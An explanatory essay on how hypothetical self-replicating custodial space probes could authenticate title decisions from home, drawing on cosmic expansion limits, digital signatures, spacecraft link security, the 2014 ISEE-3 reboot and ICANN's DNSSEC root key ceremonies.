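# How distant custodial space probes could authenticate later instructions

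## Why distant custodial probes would need later instructions

A custodial probe is a hypothetical self-replicating spacecraft that would take hold of a star system or a whole galaxy and keep its resources unused until someone named the owners. The idea comes from a small literature on how a technologically mature civilisation might settle space. The probes in this literature usually travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and build what they need from local material on arrival. A later instruction, called the title decision, would establish who owns what a probe holds. The civilisation would send it from home perhaps a few centuries, or perhaps a few billion years, after launching the probe. When the decision arrived, the probe would need some way to distinguish it from a forgery, an order extracted under threat, and an order its senders had since withdrawn.

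Very little has been written directly about how probes could authenticate instructions over millions of years. Writers on space governance mostly ask who should decide and what rules should bind settlers. Engineers, lawyers and navies have considerable experience checking orders, but only over years or decades. Conclusions about probes based on that experience are inferences, and some extrapolate far beyond it.

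### The case for launching first

The physical reason for haste is that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Galaxies beyond our own small cluster are receding from us, and past a certain distance the gap widens faster than light can close it. If the expansion were purely exponential, the state it is approaching as matter thins out, light leaving the Milky Way today could eventually reach any galaxy now within about 17.4 billion light-years, but none beyond that. This limiting distance (R) shrinks by one light-year a year, measured in today's distances, and the volume inside it shrinks by about one part in 5.8 billion a year.

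That justifies less haste than it might seem to. If about ten billion galaxies are in reach, a count that could be wrong by a factor of several, one or two are lost each year. This is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but a negligible share of the total. A civilisation that waited a thousand years before its first launch would lose less than 0.00002% of the volume it could have reached. It would lose about 0.017% by waiting a million years, and 1.7% by waiting a hundred million. So if people could settle the division of the cosmos within a few centuries, the expansion of space would give them almost no reason to launch before they had finished.

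Rivalry is a better reason to send custodial probes. Where anyone may keep whatever they can grab, those who wait lose out to those who rush, and a probe that only holds a galaxy prevents the next arrival from taking it. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, raises a similar worry that a single country or company able to seize unowned resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. Custody addresses this worry by separating possession from ownership, so that arriving first no longer determines who benefits.

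However, a civilisation with enough control to make everyone's probes custodial could probably also make everyone wait, which is much simpler. Custody looks worth its complications mainly if the civilisation cannot delay launches but can still influence what the early probes are built to do, or if the dispute over ownership might last tens of millions of years.

The argument might well last a long time. A division agreed early would reflect who happened to be rich or powerful at that moment, and it would bind people who do not exist yet. Leaving a galaxy unused in the meantime wastes fairly little of it. Its stars keep burning, but fusing hydrogen releases only about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, so a galaxy left untouched for a few billion years still has nearly all of its matter.

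### Instalments and nightwatchmen

Two publications from 2026 contain most of the elements of such a plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, is a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. It is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on space governance raises the idea of distributing resources in instalments: a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. The supplement also warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the dangerous years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Instalments should lessen that competition, since anyone who does badly in one round can hope to do better in later ones, and each round can correct the mistakes of the one before.

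If "and so on" means that each instalment comes ten times later than the one before, the tenth is due ten billion years from now. Until then, somebody or something has to look after the undistributed part and act on each new distribution.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, August 2026) describes a machine that could serve as a custodian, though it was designed to enforce laws, which is difficult at these distances. On Earth a state punishes offenders after the fact. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, the galaxy's neighbours may need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response, and each would rather leave the others to supply the effort and resources. Forethought therefore proposes putting enforcement in place beforehand. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard with a narrow remit, called a "nightwatchman" after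 the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack.

In each colony the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, which might mean monitoring industry and any new superintelligence that the colonists build. It would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. And it would prevent three kinds of harm that a single rogue settlement could inflict on all the rest:

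- a wasteful race for resources, in which settlers burn up much of what they find in order to reach the next place sooner;
- acts that might destroy everything, such as triggering vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction that would spread at the speed of light if physics allows it at all;
- the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Colonists could also ask a custodial probe to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, which would otherwise be nearly unenforceable. Forethought credits the AI Futures Project's supplement with the suggestion and adds that others had thought of it earlier. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guard as the centrepiece of an AI treaty between the United States and China. That guard would be on the same planet as the people instructing it, so they could quickly clear up any doubt about an order.

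Forethought's nightwatchman would guard settled galaxies rather than unowned ones. A machine that can police a populated galaxy could presumably look after an empty one, but either would need a way to take later instructions, and that part of the design is unfinished. Forethought says the nightwatchman should take policy updates from "legitimate authorities", for example if everyone votes to add a prohibition, or if someone discovers a new way of destroying the universe and the guards need to know what to look for. In its notes, Forethought leaves open who gets to vote and how. It adds that settlements far enough away will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre, and that warnings about new dangers may never be necessary, because a civilisation would probably have worked out the relevant physics before it expanded.

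The article does not explain how a guard would recognise a legitimate authority or distinguish that authority's messages from anyone else's. It refers readers to the AI Futures Project's supplement for ideas on choosing and revising the code. The gap is understandable in a short sketch of a whole system of government, but these questions are most of the problem for a custodial probe, which does nothing of consequence until it accepts a title decision.

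Forethought lists two relevant drawbacks. The first is that a code that is too hard to update may lock in a moral error, while one that is too easy to update invites rogue actors to rewrite it. The second is that if all the guards are identical, one bug exposes every colony at once, but varied designs raise the chance that at least one is faulty. Both problems seem most serious in the component that checks incoming instructions, because a flaw there gives an outsider control of the rest of the machine.

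Forethought also thinks it "imprudent to send out probes first and nightwatchmen later", since a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a guard that set off late. It would accept delaying the launches so that people can settle the design and the rules first. The main alternative to custody is to settle ownership before launch as well. The builders could then write the decision into the probe and check it on the ground, so the probe would not have to authenticate it in flight. How much custody gains over this simpler plan depends on the distances.

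### How long a title decision can wait

Over short distances, the expansion of space hardly matters. A probe travelling at speed v takes d/v to cover a distance d, and a radio or laser message takes d/c, where c is the speed of light. A message sent within d(1/v − 1/c) of the launch therefore arrives no later than the probe. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, that head start is about 278,000 years if the probe flies at 0.9c and about 25,000 years at 0.99c. At either speed, people could debate what to do with Andromeda for longer than recorded history and still get their decision there before the probe.

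| Distance to target (light-years) | Time to decide, probe at 0.9c | Time to decide, probe at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 years | about 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 111 years | 10 years |
| 50,000 (within the Milky Way) | 5,600 years | 505 years |
| 2.5 million (Andromeda) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100 million | 11 million years | 1 million years |

If probes travel at 0.9c, an instalment due in a century causes no delay on arrival at targets more than 900 light-years away, and one due in a millennium causes none beyond 9,000 light-years. Nearer targets need custody, meaning that the probe takes hold and waits. Later instalments require custody at nearly all targets.

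For remote galaxies the expansion takes over and a hard deadline appears. Under purely exponential growth, distances increase by a factor of e (about 2.718) every 17.4 billion years. In a short interval at a time t from now, light covers a certain stretch of space, but that stretch corresponds to a smaller one today, smaller by the factor e^(−t/R), with t in years and R in light-years. Adding up all the stretches from the moment of sending to the end of time gives R·e^(−t/R). That is how far, in today's distances, a message sent at time t can ever get. Setting it equal to the galaxy's present distance d gives the last useful moment for sending:

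t = R ln(R/d)

For a galaxy now 10 billion light-years away, the deadline is about 9.6 billion years from now, and for one at 15 billion light-years it is about 2.6 billion. These figures are about a billion years too late because they assume purely exponential expansion, and the universe still contains enough matter to make its expansion differ from that. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), which uses a model that includes this matter, puts the present limit of what we can affect at about 16.5 billion light-years. That model gives deadlines of about 8.5 and 1.7 billion years for the same two galaxies. Andromeda has no such deadline because gravity binds it to the Milky Way.

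A message sent close to its deadline arrives very late. Under the exponential formula, light that leaves today for the galaxy at 10 billion light-years arrives about 15 billion years from now. Light that leaves in 5 billion years arrives about 30 billion years from now, and light that leaves in 9 billion years arrives about 67 billion years from now. The expansion of space stretches and weakens the signal throughout the journey.

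The formula also gives the time lost under the simpler plan of deciding first and launching afterwards. For a probe that keeps up a speed v relative to the galaxies it passes, the launch deadline is R ln(vR/cd), which is earlier than the deadline for sending a useful message by R ln(c/v), whatever the distance. This gap is 1.8 billion years at 0.9c and 175 million at 0.99c. (A probe that coasts loses speed to the expansion, so it must leave earlier and its gap is wider.) Custody can add that much time for deliberation for any one remote galaxy. The gap is long by human standards, but it shrinks as probes get faster, and a civilisation with probes close to the speed of light could get nearly the same result by launching later with the final instructions on board.

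On the reading above, the tenth instalment is due in ten billion years. By then, about 82% of the volume now in reach will lie beyond the range of any message. Custodians there would be holding galaxies for a distribution they could never hear about. Their designers have to either decide at launch what the custodians should do after that long without a message, or assign the remote galaxies in the early instalments and keep only nearby ones for the later instalments.

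Light leaving today can cover at most R in total, over all its trips, and each crossing between home and the galaxy uses up d. Even a probe that flew at almost the speed of light could send home word of its arrival only if d is below R/2, or 8.7 billion light-years. It could ask a question on arrival and get a reply only if d is below R/3, or 5.8 billion light-years. Beyond that distance, a probe that had reached its post could not check a doubtful message with home. Within it, the probe could check, but very slowly, since even the round trip from Andromeda would take about five million years.

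### What a probe would have to establish

Before acting on a title decision, a probe would need to check that the key holders sent it, that they were entitled to send it, and that it is their most recent decision.

Whether an instruction was signed with the right key, whether the signer was entitled to issue it, and whether it is the latest instruction are separate questions. If a clerk steals the key and signs a false decree, the signature is valid but the clerk had no authority to issue the decree. If a lawful government signs a division and replaces it two centuries later, the original is validly signed and was issued with authority, but it should no longer have any effect. Cryptography can reliably verify that the right key was used and can partly establish whether an instruction is the latest, but it can do almost nothing to establish entitlement.

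A good way to authenticate later instructions uses two tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any message into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a message that gives that value from the value alone. For signing, it must also be infeasible to find two messages with the same value. A digital signature is a value that the signer makes with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signer normally signs the hash of a message rather than the message itself, which keeps the arithmetic small however long the message is.

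A toy example shows how signing and checking work. Suppose the hash of a word is the sum of its letters' places in the alphabet, keeping only the remainder after division by 33. HOLD gives 8 + 15 + 12 + 4 = 39, which leaves 6. The signer's private key is the number 7. She raises 6 to the seventh power, gets 279,936, and divides by 33, which leaves 30. She sends HOLD with the signature 30. The probe carries only the public key, the numbers 3 and 33. It cubes 30 to get 27,000 and divides by 33, which leaves 6. This matches its own hash of HOLD, so it accepts the instruction.

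Suppose someone changes the word to SELL in transit but leaves the signature alone. SELL adds up to 48, with remainder 15, but the signature still yields 6, so the probe rejects the message. To sign SELL properly, the attacker would need the 7, which the probe never held.

The toy scheme also fails in the two places where real schemes can fail, the hash and the signature. The hash fails because the letters of ENABLE also add up to 39, so the signature on HOLD is equally valid for ENABLE, and an attacker can swap one for the other. The signature fails because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. They subtract one from each factor, multiply the results to get 20, and look for a number, such as 7, that leaves a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 3 and the product is divided by 20. RSA, the real version of this scheme, commonly uses a number of more than 600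 digits in place of 33, and its safety depends on nobody being able to factor that number.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a check value that does a similar job with one secret key instead of a pair. The sender and receiver share the key, and each uses it to compute the value from the message. In a toy version, the secret is 11, which is added to the letter sum before taking the remainder. HOLD then gives 39 + 11 = 50, remainder 17, and the probe repeats the sum to check. Anyone who sees a single message can work out the secret in this toy, but real MACs mix the key in so thoroughly that an eavesdropper learns nothing useful. MACs are fast, and many of them rest on simpler assumptions than RSA does. However, anyone who can check a message can also create one, so a probe holding the secret 11 can compute a valid code for SELL as easily as its makers can.

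A probe that relies on signatures launches with a root key, a public key that it trusts from the start and that is the basis for everything it trusts later. If its operators want to change keys, fix a flaw in the signature scheme or replace the software that checks signatures, the probe can accept the change only if something it already trusts authenticates it.

### Who would attack, and how

A forger tries to produce a message that passes authentication without the key. On Earth, well-chosen signature schemes have resisted forgery for the working life of most devices, and users switch schemes when one weakens. A custodial probe's scheme would be exposed for much longer. A probe bound for Andromeda would spend more than 2.5 million years in flight and might then hold that galaxy for far longer, and anyone could study its original scheme throughout. Home can send a better scheme, but the probe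 must use the old one to verify it. If a forger breaks the old scheme and gets a replacement root key to the probe before home's replacement arrives, the forger will control the probe, which will reject every later genuine message as fake.

A captured signer is harder to deal with because nothing in the message is wrong. Key capture means gaining control of enough keys or key holders to issue valid signatures without legitimate authority, whether through theft, bribery, threats, infiltration or conquest. In the toy scheme above, the resulting signature is the same number as a willing signature on the same words, so no analysis at the receiving end could tell them apart. Designers can make capture harder, for instance by using a threshold signature, which requires any t of n key holders to sign together. A superintelligent guard might also judge for itself whether an order is legitimate, but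 it would then be exercising much of the power that its makers meant to keep at home.

Capture can happen without malice. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. The delay to Andromeda is ten million times that. While a title decision could still be useful, the body that holds the keys might split into two bodies that each claim to be its successor, change so much that its founders would not have recognised it, or die out and leave the keys to whoever finds them. A probe could verify a signature in each of these cases, but whether the signers were entitled to speak for anyone would depend on events at home, and the probe would know only what somebody chose to transmit about those events.

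The jammer cannot forge messages, but it can mislead the probe by blocking some of the genuine ones. Suppose home sends an order dividing a galaxy in year 1,000 and, after a scandal, sends a revocation (a message that cancels a key or an earlier instruction) in year 1,200. If the jammer lets the order through and blocks the revocation, the probe has a genuine order from the right people, who no longer want it carried out. Serial numbers only partly solve this problem. A probe that receives message 7 and then message 8 can tell which is later, but not whether home also sent a message 9. Serial numbers do let the probe reject an old copy of message 7 that an attacker resends, provided the probe remembers receiving message 8.

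Expiry dates would limit the damage from old orders, but they would make the probe depend on a clock. On a flight to Andromeda at 0.99c, the probe's own clock would advance by about 356,000 years while some 2.5 million passed at home, so the probe would have to correct for its speed or work out the date from the sky. A fixed waiting period between receiving an order and acting on it is a cruder precaution. It gives a revocation time to arrive, and an attacker trying to block the revocation would have to keep jamming for the whole period. Unlike most receivers, a custodian can build copies of its antenna all over a galaxy, and the attacker would have to jam every one of them.

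The remaining adversary steals a probe's secrets by capturing the probe and taking it apart. We have to assume that somebody eventually will do this, because self-replication produces an immense number of copies, many of them unwatched, and each carries the same memory. This seems to rule out MACs for title decisions, since all the probes would share one secret and a thief who opened a single copy could issue orders to every other. If the probes rely on signatures, the thief finds a public key, which doesn't help forge anything.

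Even with signed instructions, a thief who captures a probe can rebuild it to ignore its root key and spend what it was guarding, but the loss is limited to what that probe controlled. If the probes also hold private keys for reporting home or coordinating with one another, the thief can use the stolen keys to send false messages in the probe's name, such as telling its neighbours that a valid revocation has arrived. Each probe should therefore require the original message with home's signature and give no weight to another probe's claim that such a message exists. Probes can then pass a title decision from star to star across a galaxy without having to trust the probes that relay it.

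All four attacks bear on how readily the probe should accept an order. A probe that accepts too readily may give a galaxy to a thief, and nobody can restore what the thief spends. The galaxy sits idle if the probe is too strict, but home can send the order again with better proof. Too much caution is therefore the less harmful mistake while messages can still arrive. That changes as the deadline approaches, R ln(R/d) from now, because a genuine order that the probe rejects near the end may be the last one it receives.

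## How outsiders commanded the retired ISEE-3 spacecraft

The International Sun-Earth Explorer 3 (ISEE-3) is a retired NASA spacecraft that a private team took over by radio in 2014. NASA launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of particles flowing from the Sun. It completed its main mission in 1981 (Via Satellite, 2014) and went on to observe two comets. SpaceNews dates its retirement to 1997. According to eoPortal, an online directory of space missions, NASA stopped tracking it after 1999, closed its control centre, and got rid of the special equipment for reaching it through the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas. The agency later had no money to rebuild that equipment.

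ISEE-3's transmitter was still on in March 2014, when a 20-metre dish at Bochum in Germany picked up its carrier, the plain radio wave to which a transmitter adds data. The spacecraft was due to fly past the Earth and Moon that August, and a well-timed engine burn beforehand could have brought it back to a useful position between the Earth and the Sun. Skycorp, a small Californian company run by the engineer Dennis Wingo, offered to attempt the manoeuvre and raised more than $125,000 from the public.

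NASA and Skycorp signed an agreement on 21 May, which NASA described as its first for a spacecraft it no longer used. The agreement required NASA to approve each stage separately and let it withdraw permission at any time. Export controls covered the command documents, so Skycorp could have them only under a non-disclosure agreement. NASA had destroyed some of the records under its normal retention rules and would not search for more.

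The team replaced the lost equipment with a software-defined radio, which does in code what older radios did in purpose-built circuits. The model they used cost about $1,700, according to *Rebooting the ISEE-3 with USRP Software Defined Radios*, an article on a hobbyists' site. In *Using GNU Radio to Talk to ISEE-3*, Malsbury (2014) recalls taking a couple of days to design the part that turns command bits into a radio signal. Finding a big enough transmitter was harder, and the team eventually installed its own amplifier on the 300-metre radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. The team sent its first successful command on 29 May, 47 days after the project began, according to Wingo's slides, *ISEE-3 Reboot Project* (2014).

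By 9 June the team had changed the craft's data rate and tested a backup memory, though only about half of the commands it sent were working. It also fired the thrusters but never managed to change the spacecraft's course, and ISEE-3 flew past Earth. NASA had warned in its agreement that the craft would then not return for thousands of years, while Hackaday's *Open Sourcing Satellite Telemetry* put the wait at a decade or two.

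### What the spacecraft checked

ISEE-3 almost certainly did not check who was sending it commands. Wingo's slides list the documents, radio, amplifier and Arecibo time the team had to obtain before it could transmit, but they do not mention a key. Hackaday says the craft had no computer, which makes a cryptographic check unlikely, although a dedicated circuit could in principle have done one. Hoffman describes commands for SAS-3, another NASA satellite of the period, as 64-bit words with each bit sent as one of two audio tones. A receiver can test whether such a word is well formed, but anyone with the manual can produce one that passes.

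Only restricted documentation and the cost of a very large dish had kept outsiders from commanding ISEE-3, and neither barrier lasts. In 2014, two engineers took a few days to do work that had once needed NASA's own special hardware. A custodial probe that relied on an obscure format would give outsiders millions of years to work it out. If NASA had cancelled its agreement with Skycorp on 30 May, the company would have been legally required to stop, but the spacecraft would still have carried out Skycorp's commands.

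NASA had undoubted authority over ISEE-3 but no means of exercising it. If the craft had required a secret key from 1978, that key might well have been lost like the other records, and then nobody could have commanded it. The heirs of whoever launches a custodial probe could likewise be clearly entitled to issue a title decision but lack the private key, the message format or a working transmitter.

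The builders of a probe could protect its message format from loss by publishing it in many durable copies. This need not weaken security, because cryptographers have long held to Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. The builders would have to keep only the private key both secret and safe from loss.

### How a modern spacecraft checks a command

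Spacecraft designers now have standard ways to authenticate a sender. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats, publishes a standard for securing the radio link. The standard usually relies on shared secret keys. Engineers load master keys and session keys onto the craft before launch. Session keys protect everyday commands, while master keys protect only the delivery of new session keys, which gives an eavesdropper little chance to study the master keys.

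Suppose an operator wants to send HOLD as command number 8. The ground station adds a header containing the number 8 and an index showing which session key applies. It then computes a MAC over the header and the command and attaches it. In the toy MAC used earlier, the letters of HOLD add up to 39 and the secret is 11. Adding 39, 11 and the command number 8 gives 58, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 33. The craft looks up the key, repeats the calculation and also gets 25. It then checks that 8 is higher than the last command number it accepted, carries out the command, and stores 8 as the last accepted number.

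An attacker who records this transmission and replays it will fail, because 8 is no longer higher than the stored number. If he changes the number to 9, the correct check value becomes 26, but his copy still has 25. Guessing 26 is easy in this toy example, but *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (Savchenko, 2025) points out that CCSDS requires 128-bit check values. A blind guess at one of those has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

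The craft must not store the new number until it has verified the MAC. Otherwise anyone could send it an invalid command numbered four billion, and it would then reject every genuine command with a lower number.

Savchenko applies the same checks to emergency messages from a satellite to the ground. Each message carries a counter and a timestamp, and the receiver rejects anything more than two seconds old. This limit easily accommodates a clock that drifts by about 130 milliseconds in twelve hours. At that rate, the clock would be off by three years after a million years, so a custodial probe would have to depend mostly on the counter.

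Counters have a weakness that matters more for probes than for satellites. Savchenko notes that if ground stations do not share their counters, an attacker may be able to replay one genuine message to several of them. A self-replicating probe keeps creating new receivers. A copy whose counter started at zero would accept any order home had ever authenticated, including withdrawn ones, so each parent has to pass on its counter along with its software.

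To replace session keys by radio, the operator encrypts the new ones under a master key and sends them in an authenticated command. This works only while the master keys stay secret. *Fuel as Identity* (Birkel, Hamad and Steinhorst, 2026) cites an industry analysis of the CCSDS procedures which found that an operator could never again shut out an attacker who had learned all the keys. The attacker can read each new key as the operator sends it, and can also send keys of his own.

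Shared keys are still a sensible choice for one operator and one craft. Both are known before launch, the keys take little computation to use, and there are no certificates to look up. Shared keys cause problems when there are more parties. If every pair among a thousand satellites needs its own key, the operators have 499,500 keys to manage. If ten governments share one key instead, any of them can forge an order in another's name, and nobody can prove which one did it.

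With billions of probes, supplying keys to newly built ones is a harder problem than the number of keys. Each of ten billion probes could have its own key, and attaching a separate MAC for each probe to every order would add only about 160 gigabytes. But probes build other probes far from home, and each new one needs a key. If the parent invents the key, news of it has to reach home, which takes 2.5 million years from Andromeda. If the parent derives the key from its own, a thief who opens one probe can work out the keys of all its descendants.

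### Public keys for many parties

With public keys, a probe can check commands without holding any secret, but it needs some way to know who owns each key. On the internet, certificate authorities sign certificates that state who owns a key. A receiver follows the chain of signatures back to a root key it already trusts. It must also check that the certificate hasn't been revoked, either by fetching a revocation list or by asking the authority. Many engineers had dismissed both methods for networks with long delays, since a signal might take many minutes to reach the authority, or the authority might be behind the Sun.

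*KeySpace* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024) tested that view in a simulated network of satellites and ground stations at the Earth, the Moon and Mars. When every query had to go to a single authority on Earth, the checks added a lot of delay. Placing a subordinate authority in each part of the network cut the average added delay by about 96%.

They also measured how quickly a revocation made a stolen key useless. Without jamming, the revocation on average reached each part of the network before the thief's messages, and in the worst case full protection took about 24 minutes, mostly because of light travel time. When an attacker jammed the relay links so that half of the messages failed, the average rose to about 45 minutes and the worst case to 1 hour 48 minutes. The researchers then had the relays drop any message that used a revoked key. This change, combined with a faster way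 of checking certificates, cut the average under the same jamming to less than 12 minutes and the worst case to about an hour.

In *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems*, Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker (2026) propose two designs for moving the work of certificate authorities into orbit. One design issues certificates on the ground and puts validation servers in orbit. A "bridge" authority on the ground exchanges certificates with each space agency's own system, so that one agency's satellite can check another agency's certificate. In the other design, an authority in orbit issues the certificates as well.

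Nobody has built either system, and the performance figures are calculated from distance and the speed of light. A satellite in low orbit could query a server in medium orbit and get an answer in about 60 milliseconds. A query to the ground through a relay satellite would take about 492 milliseconds, and a satellite without a relay might wait up to a day for the right ground station to come into view.

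The bridge could help custodial probes because it would let several governments endorse a title decision without giving up their own root keys. Most of the rest would work poorly for such probes. Yasmin and colleagues expect space missions to use certificates that last one to three years, which would expire before reaching even the nearest star. An authority stationed in Andromeda would know only what home had told it 2.5 million years earlier. Thieves could also steal its private key and use it to declare a revoked certificate valid. Yasmin and colleagues count on fines, sanctions and damage to reputation to deter a dishonest authority, but these would not deter one in another galaxy.

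It therefore seems better for a probe to check signatures itself against a few long-lived root keys, provided its operators can safely replace those keys when necessary.

### Restoring trust after every key has leaked

*Fuel as Identity*, by Birkel and colleagues, proposes that a satellite's orbit can identify it even when an attacker knows all its secrets. The paper considers two satellites 1,000 kilometres apart on the same circular orbit, 550 kilometres up, joined by a laser link. An attacker has copied every key held by one of them, but the partner's keys and the operator's are still safe. "Total key compromise" here therefore refers to only one satellite's keys.

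To impersonate the victim, the attacker has to get rid of her signal. Shining another laser at the partner does not do this, since the second beam only adds to the light from the first. The attacker has to put a craft in the way. But the beam is straight and the orbit is curved, so the beam passes slightly below the orbit, by

d = X(L − X)/2R

at a distance X from one end of a link of length L, where R is the radius of the orbit. One kilometre from a satellite, the gap is 72 metres. A craft at that lower height would naturally drift ahead, and it can stay in place only by thrusting outwards all the time with an acceleration of 3n²d, where n is the orbit's angular speed. The cost comes to 22.5 metres per second of velocity change a day. A small satellite that carries enough propellant for 100 metres per second in total would run dry in 4.4 days, and a large one with 2 kilometres per second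 would last 89.

The protocol, OrbitLock, is designed to force an attacker to keep up the attack without interruption. At random moments no more than ten seconds apart, the two satellites exchange random bits and agree on a new key, using a method meant to withstand quantum computers. They mix the bits and the key into a running secret that also depends on every earlier round. An impostor who misses a round cannot work out the next secret. Once the chain of rounds has lasted longer than any attacker's fuel plausibly could, the satellites can trust all of its keys, including the first.

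From public orbital data on 9,868 Starlink satellites, Birkel and colleagues calculate that each has at least one possible partner for which a small impostor on the link would run out of fuel in about two days. They have not tested the protocol in flight, and the result holds only if a single rigid craft attacks each link and each satellite keeps the nearest kilometre of the beam clear. Two craft taking turns could hold a 1,000-kilometre link with about a sixth of the fuel. A craft hanging on a tether from a higher one might need almost no fuel, although nobody has flown a tether steady enough.

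Two probes in the same star system might use something like this if one of them lost its keys. It could not restore trust between a probe and home, because each round needs three messages in sequence. A round takes milliseconds between satellites but would take 7.5 million years between Andromeda and Earth.

### What the signal itself can show

OrbitLock also has each satellite check that its partner's light arrives with the expected strength, after the expected delay, and within 50 microradians (about 0.003 degrees) of the expected direction. A custodial probe could try the same checks on a message supposedly from home.

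The direction a message comes from is the most promising way to authenticate it. At Andromeda's distance, an angle of 50 microradians spans about 125 light-years, which is fine enough to tell the Sun's neighbourhood from the rest of the Milky Way but not to pick out the solar system. A custodian with a galaxy's worth of material could build telescopes spread over about 160 kilometres. Working together at a wavelength of one micrometre, they could separate two sources as close together as the Earth and the Sun. Sunlight and the message would arrive together from almost the same direction, so a probe that could see the Sun would not have to calculate how far the Sun had moved in the past 2.5 million years.

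However, a transmitter anywhere along the same line would pass this test. The probe couldn't detect the difference from signal strength, because a transmitter halfway to Andromeda needs only a quarter of the power to look equally bright. To check timing, the probe must send a challenge and wait for the reply, which is very slow for Andromeda and impossible for the more remote galaxies. Even then, an impostor who is closer than he claims can pause before answering, as Birkel and colleagues admit about their own timing check.

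The shape of the wave is better evidence of distance, because waves from a nearby source are more curved. Birkel and colleagues suggest that two apertures 30 centimetres apart could detect a source within a few kilometres. By the same geometry, telescopes about 435,000 kilometres apart, slightly more than the distance to the Moon, could begin to detect the curvature of light from 2.5 million light-years away. An impostor could still defeat this test with a beam that is flat enough and covers the whole array.

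The fuel requirement that protects satellites would not deter an attacker here. At a thousand times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a craft could hover on the line to Andromeda with a velocity change of about 0.2 metres per second a year. It would need an enormous screen to block the spreading beam from home, but it could add a false message without blocking anything.

A well-equipped probe could still get fairly good evidence that a message had come from somewhere near the Sun. This would be useful alongside a signature, because a distant colony that broke the signature scheme would also have to get a transmitter near the Sun or build a very elaborate fake. But a probe that accepted only messages from the right direction would also reject those from a legitimate government that had moved to another star, and genuine orders relayed by other probes.

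Physical evidence of this kind cannot show that the sender was entitled to give the order. Anyone who conquered the probe's home would acquire its transmitters and its place in the sky. Birkel and colleagues state that their method confirms a spacecraft's trajectory, not who operates it. Similarly, the signal ISEE-3 received in 2014 could not have shown whether Skycorp had NASA's permission. Without permission, the commands would still have come from the same dish in Puerto Rico, at the same strength and in the same format.

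## How the internet's root key is kept and replaced

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. Its designers gave it no way to tell a true answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a later set of extensions, adds digital signatures to the answers, and every check of those signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has kept that key since 2010 and has replaced it twice, in 2018 and on 11 October 2026. ICANN has no direct access to the computers that rely on the key, so it has had to give them a way to authenticate a new one, which is a smaller version of the probe's problem of authenticating later instructions.

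### What the root key signs

Suppose a user wants to visit example.org. A resolver, a server that looks up names for users, works down from the top of the directory. The root zone, a file covering .org, .com and the other top-level domains, contains a signed hash of the key for .org. The operator of .org signs a hash of the key for example.org, and the owner of example.org signs the address. If all the signatures are valid, the resolver accepts the address.

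Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs the zone's entries with a working key that it changes every few months. The root key signs only the list that contains the working key, much as a spacecraft's master key protects only the delivery of session keys. The root key's keepers therefore need to use it only about four times a year.

Huston (2026) points out in *Rolling the Root Key* that there is no level above the root where ICANN could publish the key for resolvers to check. Like a probe, a resolver therefore has to start with the public half of the key, which usually comes with its software.

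### A signing ceremony

ICANN keeps the private half of the root key at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Each site stores it in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign the data they receive but never release the key in readable form.

A ceremony begins when staff open two safes, each with a combination known to different employees. One safe contains the modules. The other contains locked boxes of smart cards, and each of the site's seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN, carries the key to one box. At least three officers must attend because unlocking a module takes three cards. Staff connect the module to a laptop with no network connection and load Verisign's request for the coming quarter. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the request, and the others compare it with the hash on the screen. The module then signs, and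 staff seal the equipment in tamper-evident bags and lock it away again. ICANN streams the whole event and publishes the recording and the script, so outsiders can check that the procedure was followed.

The safes also contain encrypted backups of the key. If every module at both sites failed, five of another seven volunteers, the recovery key share holders, could combine their cards to decrypt a backup. They keep these cards well away from the two sites, so anyone trying to steal the key from a backup, including corrupt card holders, would need both the backup and five of the cards.

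The agendas in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* show how much upkeep this takes. IANA is the arm of ICANN that runs the root, and KSK, for "key signing key", is the technical name for the root key. Between 2013 and 2025, IANA replaced volunteers 19 times across the 21 posts, a rate equivalent to replacing all 21 people about every 14 years. It also repeatedly introduced new modules and destroyed old ones. For a probe's root key, the appointments could be a greater weakness than the safes, because anyone who controlled the appointments for long enough could fill three seats at one site without breaking any rule.

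When the pandemic made it hard for the keepers to meet, they signed for the next three quarters at once, in April 2020 and again in February 2021. This kept the root running through gaps of eight to ten months between ceremonies. Home could similarly sign some instructions in advance in case its key holders were scattered or killed, but anyone who got hold of the signed instructions could send them early.

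### The end of American oversight

Until 1 October 2016, ICANN ran the root under a contract with the United States Department of Commerce, which had to approve each change to the root zone. When the contract lapsed, ICANN moved the work to a new affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers. This transferred legal responsibility for the key to a different custodian, but mostly the same people kept running the ceremonies.

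The handover of oversight did not involve resolvers. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the key from 2010 was used for signing until October 2018, so resolvers checked signatures the same way under American oversight and two years after it ended. IANA generated the next key on 27 October 2016, less than four weeks after the handover.

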